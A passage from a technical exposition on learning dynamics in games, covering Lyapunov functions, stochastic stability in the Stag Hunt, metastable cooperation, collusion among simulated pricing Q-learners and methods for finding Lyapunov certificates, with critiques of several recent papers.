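The first term depends on the starting point and fades to zero with time. The second depends only on the largest disturbance and is zero if there is none. So the system ends up within a distance of $x^*$ set by the size of the largest disturbance. To prove this, we look for a function $V$ that decreases whenever the state is farther from $x^*$ than that distance.

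Take two agents with a shared policy in the Stag Hunt, and let $d$ be their probability of hunting hare. If something keeps pushing them towards hare at a rate $u$ of at most $U$, the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot d = -d(1-d)(3-10d) + u .$$

With $V = d$ and $U = 0.1$, $V$ falls for every $d$ between about 0.04 and 0.246. Agents that start above 75% stag therefore end up hunting stag at least 96% of the time, despite the push. Without the push, they would return from anything above 70%, so the basin is slightly smaller with it. If $U$ exceeds 0.193, $V$ is no longer guaranteed to fall anywhere, and a constant push of that size takes the agents to joint hare from any start. Input-to-state stability can hold only near joint stag and only for small disturbances, because joint hare is also a rest point.

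This bound allows for the worst disturbance at every moment. Random errors partly cancel, so for them it makes more sense to ask what $V$ does on average. The Foster–Lyapunov condition, named after the statistician F. G. Foster, applies to processes whose next state depends only on the present state and chance. It requires a function $V \ge 0$ and a constant $\kappa > 0$ such that, outside some central region,

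$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{next state})\big] \le V(\text{present state}) - \kappa .$$

The expected time to reach the central region is then at most $V/\kappa$, however often chance drives the process out.

For example, suppose a Q-learner ignores the future and hunts stag with a partner who turns up 95% of the time. Stag pays 4.5 on average. With a step size of 0.1, each round moves the learner's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff, which is 5 or −5. If $e$ is the error in the estimate and $V = e^2$, then

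$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}] = 0.81\,V + 0.0475 ,$$

so $V$ falls on average whenever the estimate is more than 0.5 from the truth. As long as the agent keeps hunting stag, its estimate keeps coming back to the neighbourhood of 4.5.

But the condition doesn't stop the estimate from falling a long way first. Four betrayals in a row take it from 5, its highest possible value, to 1.56. Hare yields 2, so the agent switches to hare and then learns about stag only when it explores. Noise eventually causes this switch. The first run of four betrayals takes about 170,000 rounds on average, and a shorter run can be enough if the estimate is already low.

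### Which equilibrium do rare errors favour?

If agents eventually leave every equilibrium, we can compare how much time they spend at each. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays positive as the rate of errors shrinks to zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed this criterion in 1990 as a way to choose among equilibria. In 1993, Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob applied it to agents who usually play a best response but occasionally err.

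Suppose nine agents play the Stag Hunt as a group. In each round, every agent chooses the best response to the share of the group that hunted stag in the previous round, but with probability 0.05 it takes the other action by mistake. Stag is the best response if more than 70% of the group hunted it, or at least seven of the nine agents.

When everyone is hunting stag, one or two errors change nothing, because everyone still intends to hunt stag in the next round. Three errors in the same round leave only six stag hunters, and the whole group switches to hare. The chance of three or more errors in a round is 0.84%, so cooperation lasts about 120 rounds on average. Once everyone is hunting hare, it takes seven errors in the same round to return the group to stag, which happens about once in 39 million rounds. In the long run, the agents intend to hunt stag in about three rounds per million.

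Rarer errors make both states last longer, but unequally:

| Chance of an error | Average stay at all-stag | Average stay at all-hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 120 rounds | 39 million rounds |
| 0.01 | 12,000 rounds | 2.8 trillion rounds |
| 0.001 | 12 million rounds | about $3\times10^{19}$ rounds |

For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, the chance of leaving all-stag is about $84\varepsilon^3$ and the chance of leaving all-hare is about $36\varepsilon^7$. The share of time spent at all-stag is therefore about $0.4\,\varepsilon^4$, which goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so all-hare is the only stochastically stable state. Both states are asymptotically stable without errors, and which one is stochastically stable depends only on how many errors it takes to leave each.

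Those numbers depend on how the agents evaluate risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average of a random payoff $R$ by

$$\frac1\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big].$$

A positive $\beta$ gives more weight to good outcomes, which makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative $\beta$ makes it risk-averse. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. For the Stag Hunt, the share of stag hunters above which stag looks better becomes

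$$\frac{e^{2\beta}-e^{-5\beta}}{e^{5\beta}-e^{-5\beta}} .$$

With nine agents this gives:

| $\beta$ | Threshold for stag | Errors to leave all-stag | Errors to leave all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.87 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 6 | 4 |

Moderate risk-seeking is enough to make cooperation the stochastically stable outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues prove more generally that, in a single population, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and sufficiently risk-averse agents select the one with the best worst-case payoff. An equilibrium that is best in both respects is stochastically stable whatever the agents' attitude to risk, but the Stag Hunt has no such equilibrium. Risk-seeking also lowers agents' payoffs while the group is divided. At $\beta = 0.3$, an agent hunts stag when only 40% of the group does, which earns −1 on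 average instead of 2.

### How long does cooperation last?

All-stag is not stochastically stable, but it can last so long that this may not matter. In a group of 45 agents with an error rate of 0.05, leaving all-stag requires 14 simultaneous errors, which would take about 43 million rounds to occur on average. Someone who watched the group for a month at one round per second would probably not see all-stag fail.

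Physicists call such states "metastable". Supercooled water, for example, stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it enough. In *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, Avrachenkov and Borkar (2018) describe similar states in learning. The noise-free dynamics return to these states, and the noisy process may stay near them for a very long time, although their probability falls to zero in the long-run limit. When the noise is somewhat stronger, the process jumps from one stable equilibrium to another, with long quiet periods between jumps.

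For some systems, a Lyapunov function gives the escape time as well as the direction of motion. If a system moves straight down the slope of $V$, with small random noise of strength $\sigma$ added, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell's theory gives a mean escape time that grows roughly as

$$e^{2h/\sigma^2},$$

where $h$ is the height the system has to climb to reach the lowest pass out of its basin. Two gradient-ascent agents in the Stag Hunt are such a system, with $V = -(10pq - 7p - 7q)$. This function equals 4 at joint stag, 0 at joint hare and 4.9 at the pass between them, where both agents hunt stag 70% of the time. The climb is therefore 0.9 from joint stag and 4.9 from joint hare. Halving the noise quadruples the exponent, so a modest reduction in noise can prolong cooperation enormously.

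Avrachenkov and Borkar extend this analysis to replicator dynamics in potential games. They choose the noise so that a change of variables turns the dynamics into noisy gradient descent on a sphere. Since a sphere has no edges, they avoid the difficulties Foster and Young had at the corners of the policy space.

### Noise that fades near the equilibrium

Agents can stay near an equilibrium even when the noise never stops. *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2010) studies agents that learn by exponential weights in continuous time, with random noise added to their payoffs. It proves that strict Nash equilibria stay stable however strong the noise is. If agents start close enough to such an equilibrium, they stay near it and converge to it with a probability as close to one as we like.

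The reason is that these agents add up their payoffs forever. Near joint stag, stag's total score gains about 3 on hare's per unit of time. If the noise in the difference has strength $\sigma = 2$, then after 100 units stag leads by about 300, give or take 20. The noise never stops, but it affects the policy less and less. While the average gain stays near 3, the chance that noise ever pushes stag's lead $h$ below its current level is about $e^{-6h/\sigma^2}$, which is 0.25% for $h = 4$ and $\sigma = 2$.

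A Q-learner with a constant step size has no such protection, because it gradually forgets old payoffs and a short run of bad luck can always outweigh everything before it. The nine agents above also lack it, since their error rate stays the same however long they have cooperated. The payoff noise can be equally persistent in all these cases, so whether cooperation lasts depends on whether the noise keeps changing the agents' policies.

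The same distinction appears when agents choose whom to play with. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study a population that learns the Prisoner's Dilemma by policy gradient. Under the rule they call Out-for-Tat, two partners stay together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the learning agent draws a new partner at random. In an episode of two rounds, cooperation has a higher payoff on average when

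$$b\,\mathrm{Var} > 2c ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Cooperating costs $c$ in each round. In return, cooperating in the first round lets an agent keep a cooperative partner for the second. If everyone has the same policy, a new partner is just as good as the old one and this benefit disappears.

The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so two-round episodes can favour cooperation only if $b > 8c$. This condition fails when $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, though longer episodes relax it. If partners always stay together or always separate, defection takes over.

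In this model, noise can help cooperation start. The main simulations use $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, so the variance in the agents' policies has to exceed 0.067 for cooperation to emerge. It starts at only 0.05, yet a cluster of cooperators forms beside a cluster of defectors, likely because noise in learning makes the policies more varied. When all agents began with a cooperation probability of one half, Russell and colleagues could produce a cooperative cluster just by raising the learning rate.

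The noise in these policies fades as an agent approaches always cooperating or always defecting. Russell and colleagues prove that a long-run distribution exists, but it is not unique, and they expect it to concentrate at those two extremes. The starting population can therefore permanently affect the outcome. The nine agents with a constant error rate, by contrast, have the same long-run distribution wherever they start.

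### Collusion that lasts without being stable

Simulated pricing algorithms often keep prices high for as long as the simulation runs, even when they have no memory and so can't punish undercutting. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2026) ask whether this collusion is stable or just takes a long time to end. They study pairs of Q-learners in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and price competition where the cheaper seller serves the whole market. Each agent keeps one value estimate per action and updates only the estimate for the action it just took.

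Without exploration, the learners always settle on some pair of identical actions, and any such pair is possible, including the most collusive one. With a small constant rate of exploration, the only stochastically stable state is the one in which both agents take the competitive action.

Repeated accidental defections can raise an agent's estimate for defection until it stops cooperating, even if its partner's estimate for cooperation recovers after each one. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with $b = 5$, $c = 1$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, two agents who always cooperate value cooperation at $4/(1-0.9) = 40$. If they value defection at 0 and one of them defects by accident, it gets 5 and expects another $0.9 \times 40 = 36$ from going back to cooperation, so its estimate for defection moves a tenth of the way towards 41. Its partner's estimate for cooperation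 dips from 40 to 39.5 and recovers over the next rounds. Each further accident moves the defection estimate closer to 41, and after 36 accidents the agent values defection above 40 and starts to defect regularly.

At mutual defection, the agents value defection at 0 and cooperation at −1. An agent that cooperates alone by accident receives −1, as it expected, so its estimate for cooperation does not change. That estimate rises only if both agents cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens far less often.

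Xu and Zhao prove that every other settled state has a similar route to the competitive state, with only one error needed at each step. Leaving the competitive state takes at least two errors at once. Young's method calculates, for each settled state, the smallest total number of errors that links all the other settled states to it. The state with the smallest total is the stochastically stable one. If there are $m$ settled states, the total for the competitive state is $m - 1$. For any other state it is at least $m$, because the links must include an exit from the competitive state. The competitive state is therefore the stochastically stable one.

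The proof doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and in price competition it can take extremely long. When a seller tries a low price by accident, the update adds the discounted value of its best price to the profit it just earned, so the estimate for the low price can rise even if the trial lost money. Later the seller may switch to the low price, find that it earns less than estimated, and raise its price again together with its rival. Each cycle lowers the inflated estimates, but further accidents raise them again.

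Xu and Zhao approximate this by a random walk of $L$ steps towards the competitive state. Each exploration moves the sellers one step closer with probability $p_+$ or one step back with probability $p_-$. The expected number of explorations before they arrive is

$$\frac{L}{p_+-p_-}+\frac{p_-}{(p_+-p_-)^2}\left[\left(\frac{p_-}{p_+}\right)^{L}-1\right].$$

For $L = 50$, $p_+ = 0.3$ and $p_- = 0.2$, this is 480. Swapping the two probabilities gives about 19 billion. When both simulated sellers explored at random, steps back usually outnumbered steps forward, and the time to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. Preventing just one seller from trying unprofitable prices made steps forward more common than steps back, and the sellers reached the competitive price in a manageable time.

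A lower learning rate can hasten or delay the end of collusion. It makes each step smaller, so sellers need more steps to reach the competitive price, but it also weakens the inflation that drives them back toward collusion. At a discount factor of 0.75, the time to reach the competitive price rose, fell sharply and then rose again as the learning rate decreased.

These results also limit what we can infer from the mostly cooperative behavior that *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds for ε-greedy Q-learners in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Its proof averages the updates, so the agents' identical starting estimates stay identical. In a real run, the two agents explore at different moments and their estimates drift apart. Xu and Zhao report that the estimates can stay nearly equal for a long time, but once the agents reach mutual defection they rarely get out. With a learning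 rate of 0.005 and exploration in one round in 100,000, their simulated agents ended in mutual defection even when defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff only 7% higher than cooperating.

A simulation that ends after millions of rounds with prices still high therefore does not prove that collusion is stable. But whether collusion is stable or only slow to break down may hardly matter to customers if the market changes long before the sellers get near the competitive state.

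### A learning rule that selects collusion

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) reach the opposite result with a different learning rule. Their main application is Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and collude by producing less. If the firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe one another accurately enough, some settings of the learning parameters make every stochastically stable state collusive. If the firms are also identical, each firm's profit can get arbitrarily close to the most it could earn when all firms produce the same amount.

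The firms learn in long epochs. Each one holds a belief about how its rivals respond to recent history and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. At the end of an epoch, it may test the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails the test, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm still replaces it with probability

$$\xi^{\,f(v)},$$

where $\xi$ is a small number, $v$ is the discounted profit that the firm expects and $f$ is a positive, increasing function. The more a firm expects to earn, the less it explores.

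Applying the rule to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how strong this effect is. Let $\xi = 0.01$ and let $f$ be 2 plus the average payoff per round. Agents that sustain cooperation expect 4 per round and replace a belief that has passed the test with probability $0.01^6$, or once in a trillion tests. Agents that always defect expect 0 and replace such a belief with probability $0.01^2$, or once in ten thousand tests, which makes defection a hundred million times easier to leave than cooperation.

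Once one agent has replaced its belief, it may behave in a way that contradicts everyone else's beliefs. The other agents then fail their tests and draw new beliefs, and the group can reach any equilibrium without further exploration. Which states last longest therefore depends only on how hard they are to leave. Since the agent with the lowest expected payoff is the most likely to explore, these are the states where the worst-off agent expects the most. When all firms use the same $f$, Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable states are exactly those that maximise the lowest expected payoff, among the states where beliefs are accurate enough.

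Several features of the two models differ at once:

| | Xu and Zhao | Wang and Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | A fixed number of recent rounds |
| What agents learn | The value of each action | How rivals respond to history |
| Exploration | About equally rare at all payoffs | Much rarer at high payoffs |
| Stochastically stable outcome | Competition | Collusion |

Memory makes collusion an equilibrium because the firms can punish a deviation. Belief tests remove states in which agents misjudge one another, such as collusion that survives only because nobody has learned what undercutting pays. But neither feature explains why collusion prevails, since competition in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Collusion prevails because of the exploration rule. If agents explored at the same rate at every payoff, all the equilibria would be equally hard to leave, and the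 argument would give no reason to expect one over another.

Even without memory, agents can favour cooperation if they explore an action less when they estimate its value to be lower. Xu and Zhao cite a 2024 result by Arthur Dolgopolov that, under some conditions, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stochastically stable for Q-learners that explore this way. When their estimate for defection is very low, they almost never try it, so they rarely make the errors that would raise the estimate.

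It is unclear how far the collusion result applies to pricing software in use. The learning parameters have to suit the particular game, and the tests must fail even more rarely than the firms explore, which may require very long epochs. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method needs information about the model, as well as coordinated epochs and restarts, and that it becomes hard to compute as memory grows. The theorem also does not establish how soon collusion arrives. As exploration becomes rarer, firms that start at the competitive equilibrium also stay there longer.

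### Is cooperation exponentially unstable?

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about noise. It argues that for ordinary learners the cooperative equilibrium of a coordination game is "exponentially unstable", because each agent's learning makes it unpredictable to the other. The paper's Stag Hunt has the same payoffs as the one here, so we can check the claim against what we know about joint stag.

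Their derivation considers an agent whose partner hunts stag with probability $0.7 + \epsilon$, just above the threshold, and gives the agent's own probability as

$$p(t) \approx 0.7 + \epsilon\, e^{-\lambda\delta t},$$

where $\delta$ is the partner's exploration rate and $\lambda$ is 0.7 times the learning rate. Once $p$ drops below 0.7, they write, the agent collapses irreversibly to hare.

The starting point is the edge of the basin, where a small push can always change the outcome. The stability of the cooperative equilibrium depends on behavior near $p = 1$, where small deviations shrink as $e^{-3t}$ under the replicator equation. The formula doesn't produce a collapse either, because it approaches 0.7 from above and never crosses it. It also implies that the agents move toward this threshold, whereas under the replicator equation a shared policy moves away from it at a rate of 2.1.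 Ganguly and colleagues give no proof of the formula.

The main experiment doesn't test the claim, because the partner is not learning. At every step, the partner's policy is a fresh draw from a normal distribution, moved to the nearest valid probabilities. If the draw treats both actions alike, the partner hunts stag half the time on average. The average payoff is then 0 for stag and 2 for hare, so switching to hare is the right response. Another experiment counts against the claim more directly, because risk-neutral learners still cooperated more than 90% of the time with 40% partner noise.

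The experiments are also hard to compare because the meaning of the risk parameter $\beta$ changes between them. In the introduction and in the experiment with 40% noise, a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion, and agents with $\beta = 1$ or 2 drop to about 50% cooperation. In the main experiment, however, $\beta = 1$ means risk-seeking and gives the most cooperation.

One part of the argument does hold up. Applying risk aversion to the payoffs raises the threshold for hunting stag, as it does in the formula of Mohammadi and colleagues. As a remedy, Ganguly and colleagues propose to leave the payoffs alone and damp the learning signal from stag when the partner is unpredictable. They multiply the advantage of stag, which is its payoff minus a baseline, by

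$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat q(1-\hat q)},$$

where $\hat q$ is the estimated probability that the partner hunts stag. They state that this lowers the threshold. Their formula gives 0.68 for $\beta = 1$, but their table of predictions gives 0.58.

Whether the threshold moves at all depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the agent's current average payoff, the average change in its log-odds of hunting stag is proportional to

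$$p(1-p)\,\big[p + \tau(1-p)\big]\,(10q-7).$$

The bracket is always positive, so the direction of learning still reverses at exactly $q = 0.7$. Their algorithm instead uses an average of past rewards, which is too high just after cooperation starts to fail. If that average is still 5, the threshold drops to about 0.63 until the average catches up. At $\beta = 1$, the damping also shrinks the policy change from each betrayal by up to 20%. Both effects could help an agent survive a short run of bad luck, but neither permanently enlarges its basin.

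## Can a Lyapunov function always be found?

Every asymptotically stable rest point has a Lyapunov function, but the constructions that prove this use the system's paths, which we usually don't know, so in practice somebody has to come up with $V$. Some games come with one, a computer can search for one in others, and some algorithms force a chosen $V$ to fall as the agents learn. Theorems also limit what any single method can do for all games.

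### Games that supply a function

A game is a potential game if there is a function $\phi$ of the agents' actions such that, whenever one agent changes its action alone, $\phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Let $\Phi$ be the average of $\phi$ when the agents draw their actions from their current policies. Bournez and Cohen prove that $-\Phi$ is a Lyapunov function for the replicator equation. From one agent's point of view, $\Phi$ and its own payoff differ only by an amount it can't affect, so

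$$\dot\Phi = \sum_{\text{agents}}\ \sum_i x_i\,(u_i - \bar u)^2 .$$

Each agent contributes the variance of its payoff across its own actions. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all the actions the agent uses give the same payoff. So $V = \Phi_{\max} - \Phi$ falls until the agents reach a rest point.

Bournez and Cohen extend the result to ordinal potential games, where $\phi$ only has to rise whenever the agent's payoff does. That step looks unjustified when agents randomise. Suppose switching actions raises an agent's payoff by 1 against one partner action and lowers it by 10 against the other, while $\phi$ rises by 10 in the first case and falls by 1 in the second. If the partner picks each action with equal probability, the switch lowers the agent's average payoff but raises $\Phi$.

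Every game in which identical agents choose between two actions has an exact potential. Examples are the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the usual public goods game. But the potential tracks each agent's own gain, so it can be highest where the agents do badly as a group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\phi$ is minus the number of cooperators, and $V = p + q$ decreases until both agents defect.

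In the Stag Hunt, $\Phi = 10pq - 7p - 7q$ has a local maximum at joint stag and a higher one at joint hare. Since

$$\Phi + 4.9 = 10(p-0.7)(q-0.7),$$

the part of the basin of joint stag that $\Phi$ can certify is the square where both probabilities exceed 0.7. That is 9% of all joint policies, compared with 16% for KL divergence and 22% for the true basin. In exchange, the certificate holds for many learning rules. $\Phi$ rises whenever each agent's own change raises its own payoff, however fast each one learns.

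The other class is the contractive games, which some authors call stable or monotone. Let $F(x)$ list the average payoff of every action at the joint policy $x$. The game is contractive if

$$(x-y)\cdot\big(F(x)-F(y)\big) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

and strictly contractive if equality holds only when $x = y$. In words, when agents move from one action to another, the advantage of the new action can't grow. The crowding game in a single population is strictly contractive, because an option gets worse as more agents choose it. If $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium, projected gradient ascent gives

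$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|x-x^*\|^2 \;\le\; (x-x^*)\cdot F(x) \;\le\; (x-x^*)\cdot F(x^*) \;\le\; 0 .$$

The first inequality holds because projection cannot make the squared distance to the equilibrium grow faster. The second follows from contractiveness, and the third holds because nobody gains by leaving a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for the replicator equation with KL divergence in place of squared distance.

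### Dilemmas outside both classes

A strictly contractive game has only one Nash equilibrium, so it can't have both a cooperative equilibrium and a defecting one. The Stag Hunt isn't contractive even in the weak sense. If both agents raise their probability of hunting stag by $\Delta$, the left-hand side of the condition is $20\Delta^2$, which is positive because hunting stag becomes more attractive to each agent as the other becomes more likely to do it. Cooperation that depends on others cooperating generally has this feature.

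The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma falls outside both classes once agents can choose among always cooperating, grim trigger and always defecting. To check for a potential, let the agents change policies one at a time until they are back where they started. In a potential game, the gains of the agents that moved must add up to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both agents always cooperating at first:

| Change | Gain to the agent that changes |
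|---|---|
| The first agent switches to always defecting | 1 |
| The second switches to grim trigger | 0.9 |
| The first goes back to always cooperating | 3.5 |
| The second goes back to always cooperating | 0 |

The gains add up to 5.4, so there is no exact potential. There is no ordinal potential either, because it would have to rise three times, stay level once and end where it began. The last change is the drift from grim trigger to unconditional cooperation that makes memory-based cooperation hard to stabilise. The game isn't contractive because grim trigger's payoff rises relative to that of always defecting as more agents adopt grim trigger.

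This can happen without memory. Suppose either agent can refuse to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which case both get 1. An agent can defect against a cooperator, the partner can respond by refusing, the defector can switch back to cooperating without lowering its payoff, and the partner can then return to cooperating. The gains around this cycle add up to 6. The game is also not contractive, because the payoff from cooperating rises relative to the payoff from refusing as more agents cooperate.

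### Proving something about the rule once

In contractive games, we can sometimes separate the proof about the learning rule from the proof about the game. Suppose small deviations $\delta p$ in payoffs cause deviations $\delta x$ in an agent's policy, and the rule has a function $V \ge 0$ with $\dot V \le \delta p\cdot\delta x$. Control theorists call such a rule passive. Near an equilibrium of a contractive game, $\delta p\cdot\delta x \le 0$, so $\dot V \le 0$, and the same $V$ works in every contractive game.

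Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, use this idea to fix the replicator equation, whose solutions circle the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors forever. They add a filtered record of recent payoffs to each action's score. If the filter satisfies a strict form of passivity, an isolated equilibrium that uses every action becomes locally asymptotically stable in any contractive game. Their $V$ has one term for the scores and one for the filter's memory. Only the second term is guaranteed to decrease, so they finish the proof with LaSalle's principle.

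Matching Pennies is the simplest example of this effect. If each agent adds $k$ times the current payoffs to its accumulated scores before choosing a policy, deviations near the equilibrium shrink at the rate $k/(1+k^2)$. With $k = 0$ the agents circle the equilibrium, and with $k = 0.5$ they spiral inwards at a rate of 0.4.

### Searching by computer

When a game supplies no function, the cheapest method is to linearise the system and solve Lyapunov's matrix equation, $A^{\mathsf T}P + PA = -Q$, which gives the local function $z^{\mathsf T}Pz$. At joint stag under the replicator equation, the Jacobian is $-3$ times the identity, so with $Q$ equal to the identity we get

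$$V = \tfrac16\big[(1-p)^2 + (1-q)^2\big].$$

A separate check of the original system shows that $V$ falls everywhere in the quarter-disc of radius 0.42 around joint stag, which covers about 14% of the joint policies.

Standard solvers need a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of variables. A thousand variables are easy to handle, but for a network with a million weights, $P$ would have about half a trillion distinct entries. There may also be no solution. If different weights give the same policy, or agents never use some of their responses, the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue and the method fails.

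Abdelraouf and colleagues prove a global version, in which any two runs of the system approach each other exponentially if one matrix $P$ satisfies $PA(x) + A(x)^{\mathsf T}P \preceq -Q$ at every state $x$, where $A(x)$ is the Jacobian and $Q$ is a fixed positive definite matrix. They use a weaker form of this condition to prove global convergence in strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff matrix. No such $P$ exists for the whole Stag Hunt because it has more than one rest point.

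Sum-of-squares programming searches among polynomials. It is hard to decide whether a polynomial in many variables is ever negative, but a polynomial that we can write as a sum of squares clearly isn't. For the earlier system $\dot x = -x + 10y$, $\dot y = -y$ with $V = x^2 + 100y^2$,

$$-\dot V = 2x^2 - 20xy + 200y^2 = x^2 + (x-10y)^2 + 100y^2 ,$$

which proves that $V$ falls everywhere except at the origin. A computer can look for the coefficients of $V$ and the squares by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The replicator equation suits this method because its right-hand side is a polynomial in the agents' probabilities.

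To certify a basin, we need $V$ to fall only where $V \le c$. We therefore look for a sum of squares $s$ such that $-\dot V - s\,(c - V)$ is also a sum of squares. For $\dot x = -x + x^3$ with $V = x^2/2$ and $c = 1/2$, we can take $s = 2x^2$, since

$$-\dot V = x^2 - x^4 = 2x^2\left(\tfrac12 - V\right),$$

and this recovers the exact basin from −1 to 1. The result is a proof for a whole region, provided that rounding errors don't spoil the identity, which one can check in exact arithmetic.

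The cost grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose agents with two actions each play pairwise games and we want a $V$ of degree four. For ten agents, the program has to find a matrix with 286 rows, which is manageable. For a hundred agents it has 176,851 rows. A failed search also proves little, because some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo found a simple one:

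$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y .$$

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but $x$ first climbs to about nine million when the trajectory starts at $x = 1$, $y = 20$. A global polynomial $V$ would have to start large enough to keep falling throughout that climb, so it would need to grow exponentially in $y$, which no polynomial does. The function $\ln(1+x^2) + y^2$ works. In games the probabilities are bounded, so this obstacle disappears, but a good estimate of the basin may still need a polynomial of too high a degree to compute.

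A neural network can represent functions that low-degree polynomials can't. The usual method trains a network $V$ to be positive away from the rest point and to decrease along the system's motion at many sampled states. A verifier then searches for a state where either condition fails. If it finds one, that state is added to the training set and the process repeats. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, $V$ is as valid as a Lyapunov function written by hand. Until then, $V$ is only a guess, because it might increase between the sampled states.

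Both conditions are hard to check close to the rest point, where $V$ and $\dot V$ approach zero, so verifiers commonly leave out a small ball around it. The proof then shows that the agents reach the ball, and the linearised method is needed to show that they converge inside it. Verification is usually the step that takes the most computation. Two agents with one round of memory have eight conditional probabilities between them, and a grid over these with a spacing of 0.01 would have $10^{16}$ cells. Verifiers avoid checking every cell by bounding $\dot V$ over large boxes and splitting only the boxes where the bound is inconclusive, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

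### Building the decrease into the learning rule

Instead of looking for a function that falls under a given rule, we can choose $V$ and change the rule until $V$ falls. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization*, do this with an algorithm named HALO, formerly HALyPO. It trains robots alongside simulated human partners that also learn. Let $u$ be the update that the agents would make separately and $g$ the update that would raise the team's reward fastest. HALO uses

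$$V = \tfrac12\|u-g\|^2$$

and requires each actual update $d$ to satisfy $\nabla V\cdot d \le -\sigma V$ for some chosen $\sigma > 0$. If $u$ already satisfies this, the agents use it. Otherwise they use the closest update that does,

$$d = u - \frac{\nabla V\cdot u + \sigma V}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\,\nabla V ,$$

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient of $V$ involves second derivatives, but a second backward pass through the network gives the necessary product without building the full matrix. In nine simulated scenarios with humanoid robots, Zhang and colleagues report that HALO converged faster than the alternatives, levelling off after about 1.3 billion steps.

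This $V$ measures how much the two updates disagree, which is different from how far the agents are from cooperating. We can see the difference by applying the formula to our two games, with the sum of both payoffs as the team's reward. In the Stag Hunt, $u = (10q-7,\ 10p-7)$ and $g = (20q-7,\ 20p-7)$, so

$$V = 50(p^2+q^2).$$

This is zero at joint hare and highest at joint stag. The updates agree at joint hare because an agent that hunts hare gets 2 whatever its partner does, so neither agent can affect the other's payoff. At $p = q = 0.9$, ordinary gradient ascent would take both agents back to joint stag, but with the correction each agent's probability of hunting stag falls at the rate $0.45\sigma$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $u = (-1,-1)$ and $g = (4,4)$ at every joint policy. $V$ is always 25, so its gradient is zero and no update can make it fall. The formula then leaves $u$ unchanged,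 and the agents learn to defect.

Zhang and colleagues designed HALO for a different kind of game, in which all agents receive the same reward. This makes it a potential game with the expected reward as its potential. If each agent could calculate its gradient exactly, $u$ and $g$ would be equal and $V$ would be zero everywhere. Any difference between $u$ and $g$ that HALO removes must therefore come from how the algorithm estimates the two updates. Removing it may well make training smoother, but the theorems don't show that the agents reach a good joint policy, or that they return to one after a perturbation.

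The convergence theorem also needs more than its stated conditions. According to the theorem, $V$ goes to zero if the learning rates shrink suitably, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma $V$ can stop above zero, at a point where its gradient vanishes. The paper guarantees that $V$ won't rise only for steps up to a limit proportional to $V$, so unless the updates also shrink, that limit goes to zero as the disagreement does.

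### When agents don't know one another's payoffs

Most of the learning rules in these sections are uncoupled, meaning that an agent may respond to what the others do, but its rule doesn't depend on their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no uncoupled rule of a broad kind converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with a single equilibrium. Their result applies to rules that are smooth differential equations for the agents' policies, and it requires convergence to be stable, meaning that all eigenvalues at the equilibrium have negative real parts. They don't assume that agents try to raise their payoffs.

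Their proof for games with finitely many actions uses three agents with two actions each. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. An agent gets 0 if it matches its target. If it differs, it gets 1 with one action and $a_i$, a number close to 1, with the other. At the only equilibrium, each agent randomises so that the agent targeting it is indifferent between its two actions. Agent 1's equilibrium probability therefore depends on agent 3's payoffs, not its own. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* restates the theorem and describes the other agents' payoff parameters as invisible to an uncoupled rule.

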